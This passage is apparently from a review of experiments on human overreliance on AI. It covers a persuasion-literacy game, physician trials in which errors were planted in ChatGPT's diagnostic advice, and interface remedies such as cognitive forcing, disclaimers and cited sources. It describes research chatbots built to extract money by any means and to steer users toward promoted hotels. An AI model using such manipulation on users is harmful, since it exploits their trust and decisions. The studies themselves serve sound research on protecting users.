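Fan and colleagues tested a less conventional lesson, a game called LLMimic that takes about 15 minutes and casts the player as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally chooses between two acceptable answers by guessing which would get the higher reward. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the error score that training is meant to reduce. The game also covers persuasion. Players produce messages about losing weight that appeal to logic or authority, and see how a model can use emotion and personal details.

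In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Of the 274 people in the analysis, 141 played and 133 watched. Each then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots built on ChatGPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third helped people choose one of five hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked people to act as if it would.

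| Chatbot | Persuaded after the game | Persuaded after the video |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Money with no cause | 26.2% | 32.4% |
| Featured hotel | 44.7% | 60.0% |
| All three | 48.2% | 59.4% |

The main result is an odds ratio of 0.58. Odds are the number of people who were persuaded divided by the number who weren't. After the video, 79 people were persuaded and 54 weren't, which gives odds of 1.46. After the game, the numbers were 68 and 73, which gives odds of 0.93. Dividing the game's odds by the video's gives 0.64, or 0.58 after adjusting for people's background. Fan and colleagues describe this as 42% lower odds, but the share of people persuaded was 11 percentage points lower after the game, a reduction of about a fifth. The result only just passes the usual threshold for significance (p = .045), and the effect was not significant for any of the three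 chatbots separately.

A perfectly discerning person would refuse to give money to the chatbot with no cause but might well donate to the charity. The game reduced the share of people who gave money by about the same amount, 6.7 percentage points for the charity and 6.2 for the chatbot with no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests a general resistance to persuasion, whether honest or manipulative, and that such a lesson could also make people ignore good advice, such as encouragement to exercise.

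They also see signs of discernment in how much people paid. Among those who gave anything, game players promised more to the charity than video watchers ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). Counting the people who paid nothing, the charity was promised an average of about $50 after the game and $47 after the video, and the other chatbot about $11 and $20. On these figures, the game protected people from the scam at no cost to the charity. But only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot with no cause, so two or three generous people could change the result, and it is easier to be generous when the money is imaginary.

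The hotel results are harder to interpret because a featured hotel may have been a good choice. Game players spent longer with this chatbot (9.5 minutes against 7.0) and chose the featured hotel less often, but rated the chatbot as more truthful. Fan and colleagues treat the higher rating as an encouraging sign that people could still recognise ethical persuasion. However, the truthfulness rating measured whether people felt they had enough information to make an informed decision, and people can feel well informed by a chatbot that is steering them.

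Players rated their own AI literacy higher than video watchers did, at 55.2 against 51.4 out of 70. The largest gain was in their rated ability to explain how AI is trained, which is what the game is about. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for their ability to stop AI influencing their decisions. People with higher literacy ratings were no harder to persuade, so the gain in self-rated literacy doesn't explain the fall in persuasion. Something else about the game probably does. Practice at writing persuasive messages is a plausible explanation, because players might recognise the tactics when a chatbot uses them, but the experiment didn't test this part separately.

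### Evidence from larger collections of studies

Each of these experiments is small enough for chance to affect its results, so studies that pool many lessons are useful. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combined 57 results from 16 articles on AI classes in schools. Pupils' AI literacy was about 0.89 standard deviations higher with the classes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who took a class scored higher than about 81% of pupils who didn't.

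This is a large effect, but on AI literacy rather than on reliance. The Estonian pupils also reported knowing more after their lesson, but then made worse decisions about ChatGPT's advice. The effect didn't vary significantly with pupils' age or publication year, and the meta-analysis presents this as evidence that AI classes work consistently across settings. With only 16 articles, though, the analysis could easily have missed real differences.

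A larger literature covers a similar skill, judging whether a source is trustworthy. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 experiments with 17,120 participants. The experiments taught people to check who wrote a text, when and for what purpose, or to compare several documents. The lessons lasted from five minutes to 90 hours, with a median of 90 minutes. People who took them scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on average than the comparison groups, so the average trained person outscored about 66% of untrained people.

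The effect varied widely between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the result of a new experiment of this kind could fall anywhere between −0.33 and 1.17. If results follow a bell curve, about one in seven would be negative, meaning that the trained group did worse, as may have happened with the lesson in Estonia.

The published average may also be somewhat too high. Fendt and colleagues found little sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the average only to 0.36. But in one of their checks, about 51% of the results were statistically significant, compared with about 16% expected if researchers had reported everything. A gap like that usually means that some disappointing results are missing.

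The size of the effect also depended on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| How people search | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
| Reasoning about sources | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Judging whether a source is credible | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 |

Judging credibility is the closest of these skills to discernment, and it improved least. People learned what to look for, and to search for it, more readily than they learned to judge credibility correctly. If AI literacy lessons work the same way, tests of knowledge will make them look more useful than they are.

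Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four teaching methods (0.55, against 0.35 to 0.42 for the others), though the intervals overlap. It is modeled on professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website almost at once to find out what others say about it. This is harder with a chatbot, whose right and wrong answers come from the same source. Knowing that a chatbot is often reliable doesn't tell the tenant whether it is right about her notice period. If it links to a website, she can check who runs that site, but otherwise she has to check the claim itself. Fendt and colleagues left out studies that only taught people to check claims.

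### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation can account for all their results.

| Study | Lesson | Compared with | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | Shorter text | Immediately | More right advice rejected |
| He and colleagues | Finding AI errors with feedback | Same reviews, no feedback | Immediately | No improvement |
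| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, 2 hours | No lesson | Two days later | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |
| Fan and colleagues | Game, about 15 minutes | Video on AI history | Immediately | Less persuasion of every kind |

It is unclear whether the results differ because people learn more by practising than by reading. The French workshop supports this explanation, but the hotel-review exercise was also practice and had no detectable benefit, while Morrill and Noetel's text reportedly worked. In Fendt's meta-analysis, lessons in which people only watched or read something had an average effect of 0.37, almost the same as one-off training sessions (0.38), though the first figure is uncertain because it comes from only six studies. The French workshop also lasted about 28 times as long as pupils spent on the Estonian text, so the extra time might explain its success.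 To separate the effects of practice and time, researchers would have to give one group a text and another group practice for the same length of time.

A better explanation may be that some lessons mainly teach facts about AI, while others teach a way of checking. As the section on frameworks explained, knowing how a chatbot produces text is only a general reason to be careful. The answer to a question like "Does this prompt include everything the chatbot needs?" depends on whether the prompt is good. If so, facts alone should reduce acceptance of good and bad outputs alike, while a checking routine should reduce it mainly for bad ones.

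The results fit this pattern fairly well. The Estonian pupils accepted less advice of both kinds, and LLMimic players resisted the charity about as much as the scam. The French pupils became choosier mainly about the poor prompts. The pattern is still a guess, because the French difference was not significant when tested directly, and the Estonian text included tips on using ChatGPT as well as facts. The hotel-review exercise doesn't contradict it. Participants learned a routine, but it relied on highlighted words that were often poor clues to whether a review was genuine.

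The tests also differed in how easily people could check the AI. A French pupil could compare the problem sheet with the suggested prompt and see what was missing. An Estonian pupil had to solve the puzzle, or at least follow ChatGPT's reasoning closely enough to find the mistake. In the hotel study, nobody could find out whether the reviewer had stayed at the hotel. Lessons can teach people to use the checks available to them, but can't do much if there are none.

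The tenant's problem is more like the French one, because her lease was in the flat and the clause took a minute to find, so the Estonian result is a poor guide to whether a lesson would have helped her. On a question she couldn't look up, such as whether a landlord is likely to agree to an early exit, a lesson might only have made her more suspicious.

Participants may also have had too little incentive to use what they had learned, which would make all of these lessons look less effective than they are. The French exercises were ungraded, the Estonian pupils entered a draw for five €20 gift cards regardless of their performance, and He and colleagues paid five pence for each correct decision.

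### Whether the effects last

Three of the four main experiments tested people straight after the lesson, and Clerc and colleagues waited only two days, so none can show whether a lesson still affects people a month later. The effect could fade as people forget the lesson, or as a run of correct answers from the AI makes checking seem pointless. It could also grow if people make a habit of checking, which requires chances to practise.

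There is only weak evidence that longer teaching would help. In Fendt's meta-analysis, courses of several sessions had an average effect of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for one-off training, and the two intervals overlap. That is a small gain for much more teaching time. The comparison also doesn't show how quickly either effect fades, because people could score higher at the end of a course and still be no better off a year later.

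Like the restaurant exercise, the two school experiments told participants to judge the AI, which nobody tells them to do at home. The Estonian pupils had to answer "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" for every puzzle, and the French pupils had to say whether each answer was correct. The French pupils' second session was also in the same school, two days after a workshop on this subject, so many of them probably guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

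A stronger test would come months later, in a task that pupils wouldn't recognise as a test. For example, a school could randomly assign classes to a workshop or to an equally long lesson on another topic. The next term, a geography teacher could set homework that allows a chatbot, and hand out a fact sheet that contradicts some of the chatbot's likely mistakes. Nobody would mention checking. The researchers would count how many of the chatbot's mistakes and correct claims appeared in each group's homework. Pupils who had learned to check would leave out the mistakes and keep the correct claims, while pupils who had merely become suspicious would leave out both.

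## Trials with physicians trained to question AI

Since December 2024, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), has run three randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan who had far more teaching about AI than anyone in the experiments on short lessons. The trials show what trained physicians gain and lose when they can consult a chatbot, including how they handle faulty advice. They don't measure the effect of the training, because every physician had taken a course before the team divided them into groups.

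### The course

All the trials required physicians to have completed at least ten hours of structured teaching on ChatGPT or a comparable large language model. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the first trial's registration, specifies hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating the model's output. Physicians in the first two trials had completed about 20 hours. According to LUMS, the teaching in the first trial included how to recognise AI errors.

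The 20-hour course is ten times as long as the French pupils' workshop, and it covers critical evaluation as well as facts about AI. But it also aims to make physicians better at using ChatGPT, and people who have just learned to get good answers from a tool may trust it more. The course could therefore increase or reduce physicians' reliance on ChatGPT. Physicians who finish such a course are probably also more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, so the results may not apply to a hospital that makes it compulsory.

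### What trained physicians gained from GPT-4o

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in *Nature Health*, randomly assigned 60 trained physicians to two groups. One group could use GPT-4o alongside conventional sources. The other could not use a language model but could use anything else, such as PubMed (a database of medical research) or Google without its AI summaries. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes (written descriptions of a patient), and 58 completed the study.

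*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's pre-registration, sets out how the markers would score each case. In an invented example, a man of 58 has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and much higher blood pressure in one arm than in the other. A physician names three possible diagnoses, perhaps a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). Each plausible diagnosis earns one mark, plus up to two for the findings that support it and up to two for the findings that count against it. She then names the most likely diagnosis, which earns two marks for dissection, the best answer, or one for a reasonable alternative such as a heart attack. Finally, she proposes up to three next steps, such as an urgent CT scan of the aorta, for up to two marks each.

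Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), far more than the 8 points the team designed the trial to detect. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so the gain did not come from working longer.

GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, which was 11.5 points higher (5.5 to 17.5) than the physicians who used it. On average, physicians would have scored higher by copying the model's answers than by combining them with their own judgement. Some of this gap may come from how they prompted the model, and some is probably underreliance. Physicians beat the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these involved "red flags, contextual factors" that the AI seemed to have missed. A physician who could recognise those cases would outscore both the model and her colleagues.

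### What they lost to planted errors

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 and appeared in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians had completed the 20-hour course. They again had 75 minutes for six vignettes, but this time the team supplied ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, and physicians could choose whether to consult them. Half received the recommendations as the model had written them, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

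According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and ones that trained doctors should be able to spot. For the man with chest pain, the AI might confidently diagnose a heart attack and recommend a clot-dissolving drug, which could kill someone with a torn aorta.

Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was wider for the most likely diagnosis. Physicians got it right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

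These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the three faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for practising physicians, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Faulty advice can't have misled those who never saw it, so the loss among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. But in ordinary use, the model would presumably be wrong in fewer than half of cases. If it were wrong in one case in ten and each error lowered the score on that case by 28 points, the average loss would be about 3 points.

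Accounts of this trial differ on whether the comparison group had AI help. The abstract of a talk by the lead investigator (Qazi, in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*) describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians". This looks like a mistake, because according to the paper, the registration and NEJM Clinician, the comparison group received ChatGPT's recommendations without planted errors. Calling those recommendations "error-free" is also a slight overstatement, because the team left them unmodified and would not have removed any mistakes ChatGPT made itself.

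The slip matters because without an unassisted group, nobody can tell whether physicians with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. They may well have done better. Unassisted physicians in the first trial averaged only 42.6%, although the two trials may have differed in cases and marking.

The 14-point difference also probably exaggerates how far physicians were misled. A physician who spotted every planted error would still have to work out those three cases herself, while the comparison group had good advice on all six. She would probably score lower than that group without having followed a single wrong recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians average 85% on a case with good advice, 57% with bad advice and 65% with none. Of the 28 points between good and bad advice, 20 come from the lack of good advice and only 8 from being misled. If they average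 80% with no advice, 5 points come from the lack of good advice and 23 from being misled. A third group without any advice would have separated the two effects.

Part of the problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. If physicians defer to any confident adviser when they are unsure, lessons on how language models work may leave much of the cause unaddressed.

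### A traffic light beside the advice

In their third trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a two-part "nudge", a cue meant to steer people's behaviour without restricting their choices.

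The first part was a line reporting ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, so that physicians would expect it to be wrong some of the time. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured light for each case, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families. Under the planned rules, listed on Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the light would be red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it reached that level but stayed below 100%, and green at 100%, with a standard caution still attached.

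Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = .016). The interval is wide, and the paper is a preprint, posted on medRxiv in June 2026. The gain could have come from physicians rejecting more of the faulty advice, accepting more of the sound advice when the light was green, or both. The average over all six cases doesn't show which.

Testing with planted errors probably also makes this kind of cue look more effective than it would be in everyday use. If the researchers alter ChatGPT's answer, the three other models are unlikely to share the mistake, so they will disagree and the light should turn red. But some everyday errors come from gaps that several models share. The light could then be green for a wrong answer, giving the physician more reason to believe it than if there were no light.

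The 7.6 points and the 14 come from trials with different physicians and different models, so they don't show that the nudge recovers half the loss. The Lahore trials also don't all score answers the same way. The third trial's registration gives up to 18 marks for the most likely diagnosis, compared with two in the first trial. Suppose a physician correctly lists aortic dissection among her three possibilities but follows ChatGPT and picks a heart attack as the most likely. She would lose one mark out of about 20 under the first scheme and nine out of about 30 under the later one, which is roughly six times as large a share of the total.

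The physicians had all taken a course, and the nudge changed only what they saw on the screen. The result suggests that even after training, they could still benefit from a simple cue about which answers to doubt.

### What the researchers randomised

The effect of the course is the difference between how physicians perform after taking it and how the same physicians would have performed without it. Write $S$ for the average score. The first trial measured the effect of GPT-4o on people who had taken the course:

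$$S(\text{course, GPT-4o}) - S(\text{course, no GPT-4o}) \approx 27.5$$

The effect of the course on people who use GPT-4o is a different quantity:

$$S(\text{course, GPT-4o}) - S(\text{no course, GPT-4o})$$

The trial included no untrained physicians, so it did not measure how much the course helped. The published result would be the same whether untrained physicians would have scored 70% with GPT-4o, in which case the course added about one point, or 50%, in which case it added about 21.

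Several accounts of the trials still credit the gain to the training. In a talk abstract, Qazi attributes the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention". The paper's abstract concludes that the trial highlights a critical need for AI education, and LUMS reports that training in how to evaluate AI outputs is essential. Such training may be needed, but this trial can't show that it is.

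Others make the opposite mistake with the second trial. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, describes the 14 points as a reduction "from AI exposure," but both groups had AI advice. Patel also concludes that "This isn't an education problem," but both groups had taken the course, which could already have prevented a much larger loss. Sánchez correctly notes that training did not prevent the loss in these physicians, but that without an untrained group the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that it is ineffective.

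The top row of the table gives the real averages from the second trial. The other rows are invented results for physicians who had not taken the course, included to show how much that missing group matters.

| Physicians | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (observed) | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if the course teaches checking | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
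| Untrained, if the course changes nothing | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Untrained, if the course only breeds suspicion | 93% | 75% | 18 points |

In the last row, the course narrows the gap by six points, which looks like a success, but trained physicians do worse than untrained ones with both kinds of advice. That could happen only if the trained physicians rejected much of the sound advice. The gap alone could therefore mislead readers as badly as the missing row does now.

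### The US trial of 2023

An earlier trial in the United States seems to provide the missing group. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 physicians through three academic medical centres in late 2023. All of them could use their usual sources, such as the medical reference service UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Nobody was trained to write prompts. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have seen them in training.

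Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to physicians' scores. The median was 76% with it and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). Physicians used the chatbot in all 22 surviving transcripts. Yet GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggested that training physicians to write better prompts might improve their results. Sánchez lists other explanations, such as physicians fixing on their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these, but it did compare physicians by how often they already used chatbots. Those who used them more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 (−7 to 16), and the others lost half a point (−8 to 7). These intervals overlap substantially, and regular users differ from other physicians in more than practice.

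Trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points, compared with 2 points for untrained physicians in the United States. The trials differed in many other ways, so the difference of about 25 points does not by itself show the effect of the course.

| | US trial | First Lahore trial |
|---|---|---|
| Course on language models | None provided | Everyone, about 20 hours |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
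| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Model alone | 92% (median) | About 83% (mean) |
| Adjusted gain from access | 2 points | 27.5 points |

Physicians who had a model scored about the same in both trials, with the trained ones in Lahore slightly lower. Nearly all the difference in gain between the trials comes from the groups that had no model. If the course explained that difference, one would expect trained physicians with AI to score higher than untrained ones with AI, but they didn't. A simpler explanation fits the figures at least as well, which is that a chatbot raises low scores a lot and high scores hardly at all.

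Even that is only a guess, because the cases and markers may also have differed. The model alone scored lower in Lahore too, which could mean harder cases or stricter marking. The low unassisted scores might reflect weaker reference sources or less specialist experience. The course might even have lowered those scores a little, if physicians who had spent 20 hours learning to work with ChatGPT were discouraged by being told not to use it.

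Gains also vary between trials for reasons unrelated to teaching. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to traditional resources or to one of two ways of working with a custom chatbot. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with traditional resources. These gains of about 10 and 7 points are well above the American result and well below the Lahore one. The introduction to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a later trial with 97 participants, describes the evidence that access to language models helps clinicians in realistic settings as limited and mixed.

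### A trial that would settle it

To measure what the course adds, researchers would have to randomise who takes it. They could recruit physicians who had never taken such a course and assign half to the 20-hour course on ChatGPT. The other half would spend 20 hours on something that doesn't help with diagnosis, such as keeping medical records. Neither group would see the test cases until some weeks after the teaching.

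Each physician would then work through a mixture of cases, some with sound AI advice, some with faulty advice and some with none. The team would assign the advice to cases at random, so that no kind of advice always went with the easy ones. Physicians would write down a first diagnosis before opening the advice, so that the researchers could score their reliance as in the helpline example. The cases without advice would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from being misled. If the trained physicians showed no more discernment than the untrained ones, hospitals would do better to spend the 20 hours on something else.

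Such a trial would have to be larger than any of those above. Akhtar planned on 50 physicians to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. This trial would test whether the course changes the gap between scores with sound and faulty advice, which is a difference between two differences. If each physician saw only one kind of advice, the standard error of that estimate would be twice as large with the same number of physicians. Since halving a standard error takes four times as many people, the trial would need about 200 physicians to detect an 8-point change in the gap, and about 800 to detect a 4-point change. Showing every physician both kinds would reduce these numbers, because a physician's general ability affects both scores and largely cancels out.

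Medical schools might be the easiest place to recruit that many participants. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which second-year students attend a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then work on diagnoses with a chatbot. If a school gave the lecture to a random half of the class before the exercise and to the rest afterwards, it would have an untrained comparison group and still teach every student. Several schools could run the same exercise and pool their results. A lecture is much shorter than the Lahore course, so a null result would be weak evidence about the effect of 20 hours of training, but a school that already teaches a longer course could stagger it in the same way.

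## Experiments that change the AI system instead of the user

The traffic light in the third Lahore trial changed what physicians saw on the screen without teaching them anything new. Other researchers have tested changes like this on people with no training at all. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* sorts the remedies for overreliance by where they act:

- **Model:** developers change the training, for instance so that the model sounds less certain and flatters users less.
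- **Interface:** designers change what surrounds the answer, by adding a disclaimer, a delay or an extra click.
- **User:** teachers explain what AI systems can and can't do, or publish plain summaries of how well a model performs.

Most of the experiments below changed the interface or the form of the answer, probably because academics can rarely retrain a commercial model.

### Making people think first

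Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think at the moment of decision, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea from fields such as healthcare to AI-assisted decisions. They knew of no earlier design for reducing overreliance on AI that was supported by evidence.

In one experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others it picked the wrong one. For instance, it might suggest replacing the broccoli on a plate of rice, salmon and broccoli.

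Two designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation, and one of these added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Three designs used cognitive forcing, which made participants decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the first two.

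| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. It raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The AI gave three right suggestions for every wrong one, so these effects roughly cancelled out, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference over all meals. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, cognitive forcing would make them less accurate overall, though that threshold is rough because it depends on rounded averages. When the AI was wrong, even people with a forcing design did much worse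 than people with no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among the half of participants who enjoyed it more, cognitive forcing cut acceptance of wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the other half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The people who gained most also liked the forcing designs less and trusted the AI less when they used them, so a company that judged its product by user ratings might drop the design that worked.

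### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate how many beans each jar held. Everyone answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one change:

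- A disclaimer at the end reminded people to verify the answer because the AI "may not have complete information about your context".
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, which people had to work out.

The next table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

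| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer, the simplest change, was the only one to produce a significantly better ratio of right to wrong advice accepted (p = .04). But Bo and colleagues ran twelve such tests, covering all three designs on the logic questions and on three definitions of reliance for the jars, so one result at p = .04 could easily be chance. The experiment also used only two logic questions.

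In the jar task, withholding the answer mainly made people more likely to ignore the advice. With plain advice, people moved at least slightly towards it in 91% of the cases where it would have improved their estimate and in 85% of the cases where it wouldn't have. When they had to do the final calculation themselves, those figures fell to 67% and 57%. Bo and colleagues think some people decided that the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

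With highlighting, people rated the advice lower and said it made them less confident, but their decisions did not reliably improve. One reason may be that highlighting marks improbable words rather than doubtful claims. If a chatbot could equally well have written "one month" or "a month", the phrase might be highlighted even though both mean the same, while a fluent false sentence might have no highlighting.

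The disclaimer could have helped the tenant, since her chatbot had never processed her lease. But a real chatbot would print it under every answer, and Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Their experiment lasted about ten minutes, too short to test this. It also required everyone to answer before seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. People who go straight to a chatbot may therefore accept more wrong answers than the group that got plain advice did.

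### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and some link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the two features separately. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

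The first two columns below are the study's results. The last two show the share of questions people would get right if they kept agreeing with the AI's answers at the same rates, first with an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and then with one that is right 90% of the time.

| Answer came with | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct, AI right 50% | Correct, AI right 90% |
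|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People shown only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

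Sources improved discernment by about 16 points, the clearest gain in any of these experiments. They made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant (p = .002). Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they look harmful if one counts only overreliance. But with an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations would help more than sources alone, and both together would help most. Kim and colleagues make a similar point and say researchers still need to test these features at other levels of accuracy.

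Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who had clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. People chose whether to click, so the clickers may simply have been more careful. Some participants treated sources as a mark of quality without necessarily reading them, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had none. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, but that habit would mislead them if a chatbot cited invented or irrelevant pages.

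A third feature, self-contradiction, arose by accident in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether highlighting would also make people less likely to accept right answers that contain a slip.

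### Telling writers that the AI has values

An interface can also change how people see the AI they are using. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences as they typed. Some participants first saw bar charts of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

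The AI wrote an average of 36.4% of the final text when people saw no chart, and 23.8% when they saw the chart before anything else. Two other groups answered the value questions before seeing a chart, and their smaller reductions were not significant. The study's overall 20% reduction is an average across all three groups that saw a chart.

Even the significant result is less certain than it looks, because the reported statistics match a test on 158 texts written by only 79 people, and two texts by the same person are not independent evidence. The effect on originality was also inconsistent. Compared with texts by people who saw no chart, texts by people who saw the chart first were less alike, but texts in the other two groups were more alike.

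This study measured how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they were right to, because the suggestions themselves were neither right nor wrong. Gao and colleagues want less reliance because AI suggestions tend to make writing more generic and more Western. But most of GPT-4o's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart. Writers had hardly any biased suggestions to pick out, so they probably became warier of all suggestions, as people do after a lesson that only makes them suspicious.

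### Expressed uncertainty and citations in chatbots

The remedy that changes the model itself is to make it sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Training often works against this because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. The current version of *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, which cites work from 2026, still describes language models as unable to express uncertainty reliably.

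Developers seem to have made more progress with citations. When Kim and colleagues collected their material in summer 2024, ChatGPT gave no sources for their questions even with web browsing switched on, so they took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They already described sources as increasingly common in general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, but cited an evaluation which found that popular AI search engines often made statements their sources didn't support. Attaching a link is probably easier than getting a model to recognise its own mistakes, but readers still have to open the link to check whether it supports the answer.

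### How many errors get through

The arithmetic in the opening section can also be used to compare a lesson for users with a better model. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and its users accept 80% of those errors, or 8.

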